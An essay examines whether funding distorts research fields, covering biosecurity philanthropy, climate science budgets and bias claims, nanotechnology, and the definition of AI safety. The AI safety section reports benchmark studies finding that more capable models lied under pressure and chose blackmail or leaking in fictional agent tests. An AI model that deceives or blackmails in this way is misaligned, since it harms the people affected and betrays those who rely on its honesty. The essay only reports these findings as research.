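Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began working on biosecurity five years before COVID-19. It concentrated on global catastrophic biological risks, meaning pandemics or attacks severe enough to threaten civilisation, especially those that new technology might make possible. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* reported the funder's $16 million grant to Johns Hopkins University in 2017, its largest in biosecurity until then. The funder said it was filling two gaps: few people worked on the worst biological risks, and there was little independent policy research or advocacy.

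The best-known criticism came from Lentzos, who asked in a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether "splashy philanthropy" would make the field focus on the wrong risks. She wrote that the new money was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" and directing it to a narrow set of extremely unlikely risks, leaving areas such as natural disease, laboratory accidents and misuse by governments neglected. She also objected that a private foundation answers to no electorate, and that its influence had grown faster than scholars could examine it.

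Whether one funder could absorb a field depends on how large the field is. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, with the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation far ahead and Open Philanthropy somewhere between fourth and eighth. Most of that money goes to subjects such as surveillance and vaccines. Lentzos was writing about the much smaller group of specialists in biological weapons and biosecurity policy, for whom $16 million to one university was a great deal. Open Philanthropy also had few experts of its own, so it had to rely largely on people already in the field. In a talk published as *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, its programme officer Claire Zabel said that the effective altruists interested in the subject were "still few".

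The charge is plausible on those grounds, but nobody seems to have counted how many researchers changed subjects or recorded what work they gave up. Some may have moved because the funder's reasons convinced them. Asking them now would not settle it, for the same reason that Oreskes distrusted the oceanographers' memories.

Lentzos's other claim, that the scenarios are extremely unlikely, does not by itself show that the money was misplaced. A disaster a hundred times less likely than another, but a thousand times deadlier, would cause ten times as many deaths on average. The funder relies on that kind of reasoning. Ruhl, in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, argues that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on health security but neglect the most dangerous threats. He now works for Coefficient Giving, so he is not a neutral judge. The weakness of comparing average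 deaths is that nobody knows the probabilities, and a small change in a guess can reverse the answer. American biodefence had the same problem after 2001.

COVID-19 arrived within a year of Lentzos's article, and both sides could cite it. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* notes that the pandemic caused tens of millions of excess deaths and was still far from a worst case. But it was not the deliberate, engineered attack that most worries the funder. Some of the funder's favoured projects would help against either kind of pandemic, including cheap respirators, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar germs. Others, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, mainly help against people who want to make a pathogen.

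A similar dispute has since arisen over the AI companies. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a British biosecurity specialist. They welcome the companies' attention to pandemics but think the companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and organised groups. They are criticising the companies, not Coefficient Giving, so this supports Lentzos only indirectly.

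Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. No outbreak prompted the increase, which coincided with a jump in its AI safety grants. The funder's steady interest helps offset government cuts, but a fivefold rise in two years is also a wave, and the amount depends largely on one couple's fortune. If Lentzos was right that $16 million could redirect the specialists in 2017, the present sums could redirect them much more easily.

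## Did funding change what climate scientists found, or only what they studied?

Critics of biodefence and biosecurity funding mostly objected to its effect on which germs people studied and which they dropped. Critics of climate science make the more serious charge that government money led researchers to report more danger than the evidence supported. Heyck and Kaiser found that Cold War patrons influenced which subjects scientists chose but did not determine their results, so if the climate critics are right, funding distorted climate science more seriously than it did Cold War science.

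### How large was the boom?

The United States set up the Global Change Research Program in 1989 to coordinate climate research across its agencies, and Congress gave it a legal basis the next year. GAO's *Climate Change Funding and Management* reports that federal climate funding rose from $2.4 billion in 1993 to $11.6 billion in 2014, not counting $26.1 billion from the 2009 stimulus law. The $11.6 billion was apparently the president's proposal, and GAO's *Climate Change* (2018) puts the 2014 figure at $10 billion. The series from 1993 also misses the earliest growth, since the programme began four years before.

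| $ million, not adjusted for inflation | 1993 | 2004 | 2014 | 2017 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology to cut emissions | 845 | 2,868 | 6,567 | 8,978 |
| Climate science | 1,306 | 1,976 | 2,492 | 2,775 |
| Help for other countries | 201 | 252 | 1,013 | 1,426 |
| Total, without double counting | 2,352 | 5,090 | 10,045 | 13,153 |

Most of the growth was in technology. Science's share of the funding fell from 56 per cent in 1993 to 21 per cent in the 2017 proposal. Adjusted for the inflation rate implied by GAO's totals, science funding grew by about a third in those 24 years, while technology funding grew almost sevenfold. Science funding did worst in the middle of the period. GAO's *Climate Change* (2005) puts its growth from 1993 to 2004 at 9 per cent after inflation, and science received less in 2006 than in 1995 even before adjusting for inflation.

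Some of the growth in reported climate funding came from counting more kinds of spending. GAO's auditors found that the White House budget office had added accounts and widened definitions without explaining why. The Department of Defense had no reported climate funding before 2003, when the figure was $83 million. Reported funding for nuclear energy rose from $5 million in 2001 to $257 million in 2003. The auditors could not tell whether such accounts were new programmes or old ones that officials had begun to count.

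The 2018 report reviewed the budget documents of six agencies that received 89 per cent of the money. Only 18 of the agencies' 533 programmes had climate change as their main purpose, and those 18 accounted for $632 million of the $11.4 billion proposed for 2017, or about 6 per cent. Another 331 programmes developed clean energy, mostly for other reasons such as cheaper power, cleaner air or less dependence on foreign fuel, and 137 paid for research with several uses, such as weather forecasting.

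The 6 per cent figure understates spending on climate research, because a satellite that helps forecasters may be just as useful to climate scientists. But the $13.2 billion total greatly overstates it, because relabelling can add programmes to the climate total. Nanotechnology's budgets grew partly in the same way. The budget line for science, which grew slowly, is a better starting point for judging whether the climate boom distorted science.

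### The charge that money bred alarm

Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the fullest case in *Climate Science* (2008). After the Second World War, he argued, the government paid for science out of gratitude for radar and penicillin, and scientists earned more support by solving more problems. By the end of the 1960s, scientists had come to believe that fear brought in the money, at first fear of the Soviet Union and of diseases such as cancer, and later of environmental damage. In his view, funding based on fear rewards scientists for keeping a problem alive. He added that universities, which take a share of each grant for administration, also prefer large programmes that never end.

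Lindzen thought climate science was too small and weak to resist outside influence, and that environmental campaigners had won seats on the councils that represent it. He accused researchers of looking only for errors whose correction would bring the data closer to their models. He accepted that some of these corrections were probably legitimate, but thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that honest corrections would always shift the data in the same direction.

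Judith Curry, a climatologist then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in *Is federal funding biasing climate research?* (2015) how officials can bias a field without anyone lying, through the questions they pay for and the people they choose to answer them. Researchers need grants for laboratory space, salaries and promotion. Officials who run grant programmes want bigger programmes and headline results, and their agencies want to protect their budgets. All of them benefit from going along with what politicians currently care about.

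Evidence for either version is thin. Curry drew on a report from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that lists 15 ways in which federal money could bias science, from slanted calls for proposals to exaggerated press releases. The report makes no specific allegation of bias. Wojick, who co-wrote it, later looked for evidence of bias in *Measuring bias in the U.S. federally-funded climate research* (2016), which analysed the wording of federal budget documents and found that they barely mentioned natural causes of climate change. But the documents would look the same if the evidence had persuaded people that natural causes were minor. Three of GAO's 18 programmes also measured the sun's output, the best-known natural alternative to greenhouse gases as an explanation for warming, and the 2017 budget proposed about $35 million for them.

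Lindzen made the charge in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2006, and climate scientists replied on their blog, RealClimate. *Open Thread on Lindzen Op-Ed in WSJ* (2006) argues that alarm has never helped anyone win a grant and that continued uncertainty attracts money instead. *Lindzen point by point* (2006) adds that the most alarmed scientists ask for money for clean energy, not for more research. The budget figures fit the second reply, since most of the new money went to technology. The first reply partly agrees with Lindzen, who also thinks scientists gain by leaving a problem unsolved.

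### What scientists concluded before the boom

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how well anyone could predict the effects of more carbon dioxide in the air. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney of MIT met for five days at Woods Hole and wrote the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979). The organisers had looked for people outside the Council's climate board, hoping for "unbiased viewpoints". The group considered every known process that might cancel the warming and found none strong enough. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

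Recent weather gave the group no reason to expect warming, because the world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago, so why didn't we act* (2019). Yet the group's estimate has hardly changed. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, also estimated 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

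The 3°C estimate, climate science's central finding, is therefore ten years older than the programme said to have corrupted it. The funding boom cannot have produced the estimate, but later research could still have been biased. Researchers may have kept to 3°C partly because it was the accepted figure. Lindzen, relying on an observer's memoir, says that in 1980 two laboratory directors proposed that a national climate board censure a scientist who had criticised the models. The board dropped the motion after another member objected. If this is true, the pressure to conform also predated the funding boom.

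The uncertainty has also been slow to shrink. In 2013, after more than 20 years of organised funding, the IPCC was still giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Lindzen would expect this if scientists profit from unsolved problems, but he concedes that progress sometimes slows because a problem is hard. Clouds, the main source of the uncertainty, are very hard to model.

### How the projections turned out

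Lindzen also said that climate models had shown "minimal skill" at predicting the climate. Readers can now check that claim against *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), in which Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections with the warming that came after each was published, up to 2017. They counted a projection as a match if it differed from the measurements by no more than the margin of error. Sorting their results by date shows whether projections became too warm after the funding arrived.

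| Published | Projections | Matched | Too warm | Too cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1988 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1990–2001 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the 17 climate projections missed. All seven date from before the funding boom, and they are split almost evenly between too warm and too cool. Some missed because of wrong guesses about future emissions rather than faulty physics. When Hausfather and colleagues accounted for actual emissions, 14 of the 17 matched observations.

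Four projections are too few to prove much, and recent projections pass more easily because a short record leaves a wide margin of error. For that reason the team left a 2007 projection out of its main results. One of the four researchers works at the NASA institute that had produced some of the projections, but the team marked four projections by James Hansen, the institute's best-known modeller, as misses. The team's method also made the models look about 7 per cent too warm, because it compared their air temperatures with a record that uses water temperatures at sea.

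The test covers only global average temperature. Estimates of damage could be exaggerated more easily, since they depend on assumed emissions. Many damage studies treated a scenario with very high emissions as the expected outcome. Hausfather himself objected to this in a 2020 *Nature* article with Glen Peters. This is the critics' strongest argument, but nobody has shown that funding led researchers to choose that scenario.

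### Do assessments exaggerate?

If funding had rewarded alarming findings, official climate assessments should usually have predicted more change than occurred. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues examined past assessments in a 2013 paper, *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, and found that the assessments more often predicted too little. Arctic sea ice had shrunk faster than the IPCC's models projected, and sea level had risen at about the top of the projected range. The researchers attributed this to scientists valuing restraint and fearing to look emotional, which makes them hesitate to publish alarming results.

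The researchers chose their own examples, and they were not neutral. Oreskes, the historian who studied the navy's oceanographers, and Michael Oppenheimer, another of the four, are prominent in the public argument for climate action, and Lindzen attacks both by name in his paper. He also offers a counterexample. An IPCC summary warned that climate change would expose hundreds of millions of people to water shortage, but the study behind the warning also showed that the total number of people short of water could fall by as much as 2.1 billion. That total is misleading on its own, because more rain in one country does not help people who lose it in another. Still, a summary meant for governments should have given both numbers. Leaving one out made the summary too gloomy about water, though assessments can also be too cautious, as with ice.

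### A sceptic checks the thermometers

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected the temperature record was unreliable. In 2010 he started Berkeley Earth, a project to rebuild the record. A foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had paid for much of the opposition to climate policy, gave $150,000 of the first $600,000 or so. Muller's team used far more weather stations than earlier groups and a different statistical method. They found about the same warming over land as NASA and the other official records, and in 2012 Muller announced that he was a converted sceptic.

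A team with strong reason to find a bias in the land record looked for one and found none, which counts against Lindzen's complaint about one-sided corrections. The largest correction to the global record also counts against it, because that correction reduces the total warming since the 19th century. It accounts for changes in how ships measured sea temperature.

Muller's work shows that a funder with a strong interest does not always get the answer it would like, but the project had other donors, including a government laboratory, and Muller did not depend on a renewed grant from Koch. Berkeley Earth also did not settle the cause of the warming. Muller attributed it almost entirely to people, mainly because the rise in temperature tracked the rise in carbon dioxide. Curry, a former member of the team, found that argument unconvincing and declined to put her name to it.

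### When the government wanted a different answer

The four tests compare findings with evidence. Another way to check for distortion is to see whether findings changed when the government's wishes did. In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit emissions. For the next eight years, doubts about climate change would have suited the government that paid most American climate scientists. Yet in 2007 the IPCC, with many American authors, expressed more confidence than before that people were causing the warming. If climate scientists gave the government what it wanted, they should have softened their findings. Curry could answer that the officials who chose the grants had stayed in their jobs, and that other countries' governments had not changed their minds.

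In 2025 the Department of Energy got a finding it wanted by choosing five authors known for doubting the mainstream view, including Curry. They concluded that warming would probably do less economic harm than most people believe. Most climate scientists did not change their views. The episode supports Curry's own account of how bias works, because it shows that a patron can get a welcome answer by selecting who writes it, even if nobody changes their mind.

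### The work that went unfunded

The case that funding distorted climate science is stronger for what scientists studied than for what they found. Lindzen complained that large observing programmes and computer simulation had displaced theory, and GAO's list partly supports him. Of the 18 programmes mainly about climate, 13 collected observations, two built models and none was mainly about theory. But theory needs little money, so it would hardly show up in a list of budget lines.

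A much larger gap is in research on how people might be persuaded to cut emissions. In *The misallocation of climate research funding* (2020), Overland and Sovacool searched a commercial database of 4.3 million research grants, worth $1.3 trillion, from 333 funders in 37 countries. They looked for climate terms in titles and summaries, using one list of nine terms and another of 89, and averaged the results. By their calculation, the natural and technical sciences received $40 billion for climate research between 1990 and 2018, 770 per cent more than the $4.6 billion that went to the social sciences and humanities.

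They then took a random sample of 1,500 of the social science grants and, with two assistants, judged which were about reducing emissions. They estimated that such work received $393 million, which they describe as 5.21 per cent of climate research funding and 0.12 per cent of all research funding. These figures are inconsistent, because $393 million is only 0.9 per cent of the $44.6 billion they counted for climate research, and 0.03 per cent of the database's $1.3 trillion, though that total includes grants from outside the period. The $393 million may cover only the sampled grants. The share is small on any of these figures, but 0.12 per cent is not a precise measurement.

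The method has other weaknesses. The database covers only competitive grants, and countries such as China, France and Germany award much of their funding in other ways. The longer list of search terms includes "photovoltaic" and "electric vehicle", so it counts a good deal of ordinary engineering as climate research, which widens the gap. Overland and Sovacool also counted education research as social science, which narrows it. They declare that, as social scientists, they have an interest in more money for social science.

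Overland and Sovacool judge research funding by what tackling climate change requires. They argue that scientists have understood the basic physics for decades, yet carbon dioxide emissions rose by almost 11 per cent between 2007 and 2017, so the main obstacles are now political and behavioural. That is plausible, but evidence in their own article counts against this. The cost of solar panels fell by more than 99 per cent between 1975 and 2012. Engineers had a large part in that, and cheap solar power may change more minds than research on how to change them. Nobody has estimated how much social research is needed, and Overland and Sovacool ask funders to pay for such an estimate.

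Social science has not lost money compared with its own past, because hardly any social scientists worked on climate change before 1990. It is also unclear whether funders caused the gap. *Science for whom?* (Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu, 2022) lists studies of what scholars publish. Of 20,725 articles in 21 leading finance journals, 12 were related to climate finance. In five top international relations journals, fewer than 1 per cent of articles between 2015 and 2019 were about climate change. Editors and professors chose what went into those journals, so they are responsible for some of the neglect.

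Sovacool and colleagues also report a challenge to the 2020 result. Callaghan and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 publications and found that social science makes up a larger share of IPCC citations than of the literature. This does not settle the funding question, because a field with few grants will also publish little.

The follow-up study also shows how hard it is to do better. The team started with 114,201 possible projects from 154 research councils. They discarded more than half as duplicates, unfunded or too poorly described, then found that 45 per cent of the remaining contact details no longer worked. They eventually received questionnaires from 1,000 project leaders. One grant holder could not remember what their project had spent the money on, "or if we even did so". Among the 1,000, research on adapting to climate change received the most money, and communication studies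 and economics were also well funded. The team calls its sample illustrative because it covers only records in English and people who replied. Public funders have spent billions of dollars on climate research, but their records are too poor to show what they funded.

### Emails, trust and cuts

In November 2009 someone copied more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and posted them online, weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen. Sceptics seized on phrases such as "hide the decline", which referred to leaving out tree-ring data that stopped matching measured temperatures after about 1960. A House of Commons committee and two panels set up by the university reported in 2010, and none found that the scientists had faked results. The most thorough inquiry, led by Sir Muir Russell, did not doubt the scientists' honesty but criticised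 them for a consistent lack of openness. It also found that a graph made for the cover of a 1999 report was misleading.

The emails are poor evidence that funding led researchers to alarming conclusions. They show scientists trying to keep data and correspondence from critics they disliked, which they might have done whatever their funding. But this was still a failure of epistemic norms in a field whose claims outsiders needed to check. A year later, Curry (2010) was preparing for a panel on whether climate scientists had become too political and were risking their credibility.

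American opinion of climate scientists depends heavily on party. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 70 per cent of liberal Democrats had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information, compared with 15 per cent of conservative Republicans. Lindzen's charge had become a common belief among conservative Republicans, 57 per cent of whom thought career ambition influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. The survey cannot show whether people distrusted scientists because of the charge or accepted the charge because they already disliked the policies.

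In 2015 Curry suggested that doubts about political bias were one reason Republicans in Congress wanted to cut NASA's Earth science. She also suggested that agencies might win back trust by funding research that challenged the politically preferred conclusions. The cuts proposed ten years later were far larger. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the roughly 400 scientists writing the next national climate assessment and cancelled the contract that staffed the Global Change Research Program. The administration's 2026 budget request would have closed the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and almost halved NASA's science budget. Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026, but the White House asked for a similar cut to NASA science for 2027.

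In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced that the government would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which he called one of the country's largest sources of climate alarmism. The accusation that funding had produced alarmism was now an official reason to cut that funding. But that accusation cannot explain all the cuts, because the same budgets would also have ended missions to asteroids and planets, whose scientists nobody had accused of alarmism.

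## What happens to a field's founders and its name once the name attracts money?

When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, it also looked for lessons in how other small fields had grown. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) picked cases that resembled AI safety in mid-2016 and had good sources. He studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He looked quickly at the others, including geriatrics, environmentalism and free-market economics, and warned that his impressions of them were more likely to be wrong. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement in the United States.

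His main finding was that the obvious ways to enlarge an academic field often work. In many of his cases, the field grew after funders paid for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. But failed fields leave fewer histories, so a study that relies on good sources will tend to cover successes.

Bioethics is one of the clearest successes. From the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants raised ethical questions that doctors' organisations mostly declined to answer, and theologians and philosophers took them up. Foundations paid for the first research centres. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s, bioethicists were available. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million in funding played a major role in changing medical ethics, though he thinks the funders also got lucky. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools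 that answered a survey required a course in the subject, but 84 per cent of schools did by 1984.

In bioethics, newcomers took over a subject from an established profession, whereas in nanotechnology an outsider made the subject famous and established scientists got the money.

### Drexler's word and the government's programme

Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reproduced an open letter in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler recalled introducing the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s. He used it to mean molecule-sized machines, called assemblers, that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together with atomic precision. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he predicted that assemblers would make almost anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open up the solar system. He also warned that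 self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

President Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January 2000, though Muehlhauser credits it to President Bush in 2003. The White House's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) announced an increase of $227 million, or 84 per cent, in federal spending on nanotechnology. Congress approved $423 million of the $495 million requested for the first year, according to Nextgov's *Congress gives nod to nanotechnology* (2000). In the same article, a White House staff member said the important thing was "getting the science community out to support it". The initiative therefore depended on the support of working scientists, hardly any of whom were trying to build assemblers.

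Most of the money went to chemistry and materials science. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) reports that Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for the initiative between fiscal 2001 and 2015. *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden’s 2025 Budget*, from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, puts the total at more than $45 billion, including the 2025 request.

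The White House's own figures suggest a good deal of relabelling. They put the increase at $227 million, or 84 per cent, which implies that the government was already spending about $270 million a year on "nanotechnology" before the initiative existed, equal to 64 per cent of what Congress approved for the first year. Some of the older projects may have used the word already, but much of this must have been ordinary chemistry, physics and engineering that officials counted as nanotechnology once they needed a total. The White House's *Nanotechnology R&D* says that funding before the initiative "can only be estimated". As GAO's auditors found with climate budgets, nobody can tell from such totals how much of the later growth was new research.

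By 2003 so many activities were called nanotechnology that Drexler had started calling his goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel prize in 1996, was a leading campaigner for a national programme. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and called it the "trigger event" for his work in nanotechnology. Yet in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not exist. He wrote that a tool that placed atoms one at a time would need several fingers to control the atoms around it, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

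Drexler answered in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published with three replies in December 2003. He wrote that his designs had no such fingers and would bring whole molecules together to react, as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing working in water could make steel, silicon or most of the other materials modern technology needs. If the machine worked without water, he argued, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

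Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use conveyors and positioning arms, with reactions chosen so that correct positioning was enough to produce the right result. He pointed to the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably probably made up "a very, very short list".

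Neither man settled the question. Smalley had replaced his published objection about fingers with a better one about chemistry, while Drexler had calculations but no working device. Drexler asked twice for an independent scientific review. Smalley ignored the request in his last letter and ended it by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children", because many Houston pupils had written essays about their fear of self-copying robots.

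According to Baum, Smalley thought that talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. So Smalley, the initiative's best-known scientific champion, had a reason to want the founder's idea declared impossible. That motive does not make his chemistry wrong, but it is a good argument for the outside review.

### Did the money go to the better science?

Supporters of the initiative can argue that chemists and materials scientists had methods that worked, and that a government that spent billions on a machine many chemists thought impossible would have deserved criticism. Muehlhauser accepts that doubts about feasibility may entirely explain why Drexler's field stayed small. He also suspects that its advocates hurt themselves by courting the public before they had done much technical work, and by disparaging the chemists whose help they needed. The chemists then kept them out,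 partly because they mistakenly believed the publicity had brought Drexler's side large grants.

This is a good defence of most of the spending, but it does not explain why so little went to finding out whether Drexler was right. The answer mattered either way, because he was warning of a danger as well as promising wealth. One per cent of the first year's money, about $4 million, would surely have been enough for a review. Drexler saw some benefit in the rest of the programme, writing that work on proteins, self-assembling molecules and fine-tipped microscopes was progress towards his goal, though he doubted that uncoordinated projects would ever reach it.

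It is hard to show that the new money crowded out Drexler's field, because the field had little funding to lose. But he did lose the word "nanotechnology", which had been the easiest way to tell people what he was proposing. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's machines, while industry advocates dismissed his ideas as fantasies and had more modest products in mind. The magazine sided with Drexler, and nobody can be sure what legislators were imagining. If it was right, the distortion was that Drexler's vision helped to win support for a programme that was never meant to pursue it.

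### What counts as AI safety?

The name "AI safety" now attracts money, and people disagree about what it covers. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it should cover any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That would include work on biased decisions, privacy, misinformation and economic harm, which people who call themselves AI safety researchers often treat as marginal or as someone else's subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two narrower definitions. One limits the field mainly to catastrophes that future AI might cause, which has been the view of MIRI and other early organisations. The other makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which would leave out philosophical work on how powerful machines might behave.

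They first argue that the narrow definitions split up research that belongs together. Most technical work on AI safety uses present-day systems, and the same methods often apply to small harms and large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text it learned from.

Their second argument is that the catastrophic definition would leave researchers who study present harms with less funding and less influence when governments ask for advice. Under that definition, two papers could report similar experiments, and only the one that mentioned future systems would count as AI safety.

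Work on catastrophes might lose out under a wide definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that funders could still give it priority if it reduced more harm, though they suspect that it would not. This assumes that funders can compare it fairly with other work. As they point out, technical work is much easier to assess when the system already exists, so a funder with a wide remit may drift towards whatever it can measure. The nanotechnology initiative also had a wide remit, and the founder's question was neglected.

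Some researchers use the term "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. This looks a little like Drexler's retreat to "molecular manufacturing". Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate field of that kind under any name.

### Is a safer score just a smarter model?

Another way to draw the boundary is to ask whether safety research improves anything that would not have improved anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks researchers use to compare AI models. The title is their term for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

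They gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the same models from least to most safe on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

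| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 0.33 |
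| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly tracked capability, and they conclude that a developer could raise its safety scores by training a larger model. They name grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, because researchers can describe capability work as safety work to please a funder. They don't count such applications, so this cause is plausible but unproven.

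The results do not show that half of safety research is worthless, because researchers often use these benchmarks to compare two techniques on the same model, where differences in model size cannot mislead them. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon this practice once a benchmark becomes popular. GPQA is also an odd choice of safety benchmark, since its questions are used in experiments in which people supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

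The models are now old. The most capable one the paper lists in its sample is Mixtral 8x22B, from early 2024. The tests mostly involve answering questions, whereas current models carry out long tasks by themselves. Later studies used newer models and more tests of behaviour, but all of these studies predate the strongest models of late 2026.

Some of the same researchers later measured honesty separately from accuracy. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), they pressured models to make false statements, asked them neutrally what they believed, and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models turn to dangerous behaviour, reports almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general capability.

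Tests of AI agents, which act rather than just answer, give mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 of these tests, several of which found that more capable models misbehaved more or were easier to attack. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found the opposite for agents that operate computers, but it excluded attempts that failed before they could be judged safe or unsafe.

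In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks and two factual-knowledge exams on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that did better on the exams completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safety). When the team added newer models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, which is too uncertain to mean much.

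The four benchmarks also gave conflicting results. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models. On R-Judge, in which models label records of other agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, it labelled only 4 per cent of the harmless records correctly. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so it may overstate how safe weak models are. On R-Judge's main score, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

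Together, the newer studies suggest that tests of what a model knows or can recognise still tend to track capability, while tests of how it behaves often do not. The original worry therefore applies to some safety research but not to the whole field. The benchmarks also disagree, which creates a different problem because a company or grant applicant can choose the one that gives the best result.

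### Who gains from a wide definition?

Researchers on bias, privacy and misinformation gain most directly from a wide definition of AI safety, which gives them a claim on safety funding and a place in policy discussions. Specialists in catastrophic risk gain from a narrow one. AI companies can benefit from either, since a wide definition lets them report ordinary product improvements as safety work. Under a narrow one, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, they can talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on the harms their products cause now.

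The test that Ren and colleagues propose would draw the boundary in yet another place. Work on bias does well on it, because most of the bias benchmarks they tested were only weakly related to capability. Work on supervising AI systems smarter than people does badly, even though many people worried about catastrophe consider it very important, but this may reflect flaws in the benchmarks.

AI safety's founders are in a stronger position than Drexler was. The nanotechnology money was controlled by federal agencies that already funded chemistry and physics. More than half of this year's philanthropy for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which shares the founders' worry about catastrophe. For now, the stronger temptation is probably for outsiders to describe their work in the founders' terms. That could change as other donors and governments bring their own definitions, as the OpenAI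 Foundation has with its broad category of "AI resilience".

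## Do researchers follow the money, and what does it cost to move them?

Researchers can relabel their existing work to collect new money without changing subject. Getting them to change subject costs far more, and the best measurements of that cost come from American biomedicine.

NIH lets most scientists propose their own projects. It also runs competitions on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or children's brain tumours, and sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, obtained records of who entered these competitions and measured how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched what NIH wanted. Scientists deciding whether to enter weigh the money against the trouble of changing direction, so their combined decisions can be used to estimate roughly how much money makes a given change worthwhile.

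Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million before they changed 30 per cent of what they studied, which is more than any of NIH's common grants pays. A draft abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) puts the price of a smaller shift, one standard deviation, at four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies that the usual sum was about $333,000 a year.

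Money also mattered much less than how close a scientist's work was to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a competition's topic raised a scientist's chance of entering about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. New money therefore goes first to people already working on similar topics, which helps to explain why relabelling is so common.

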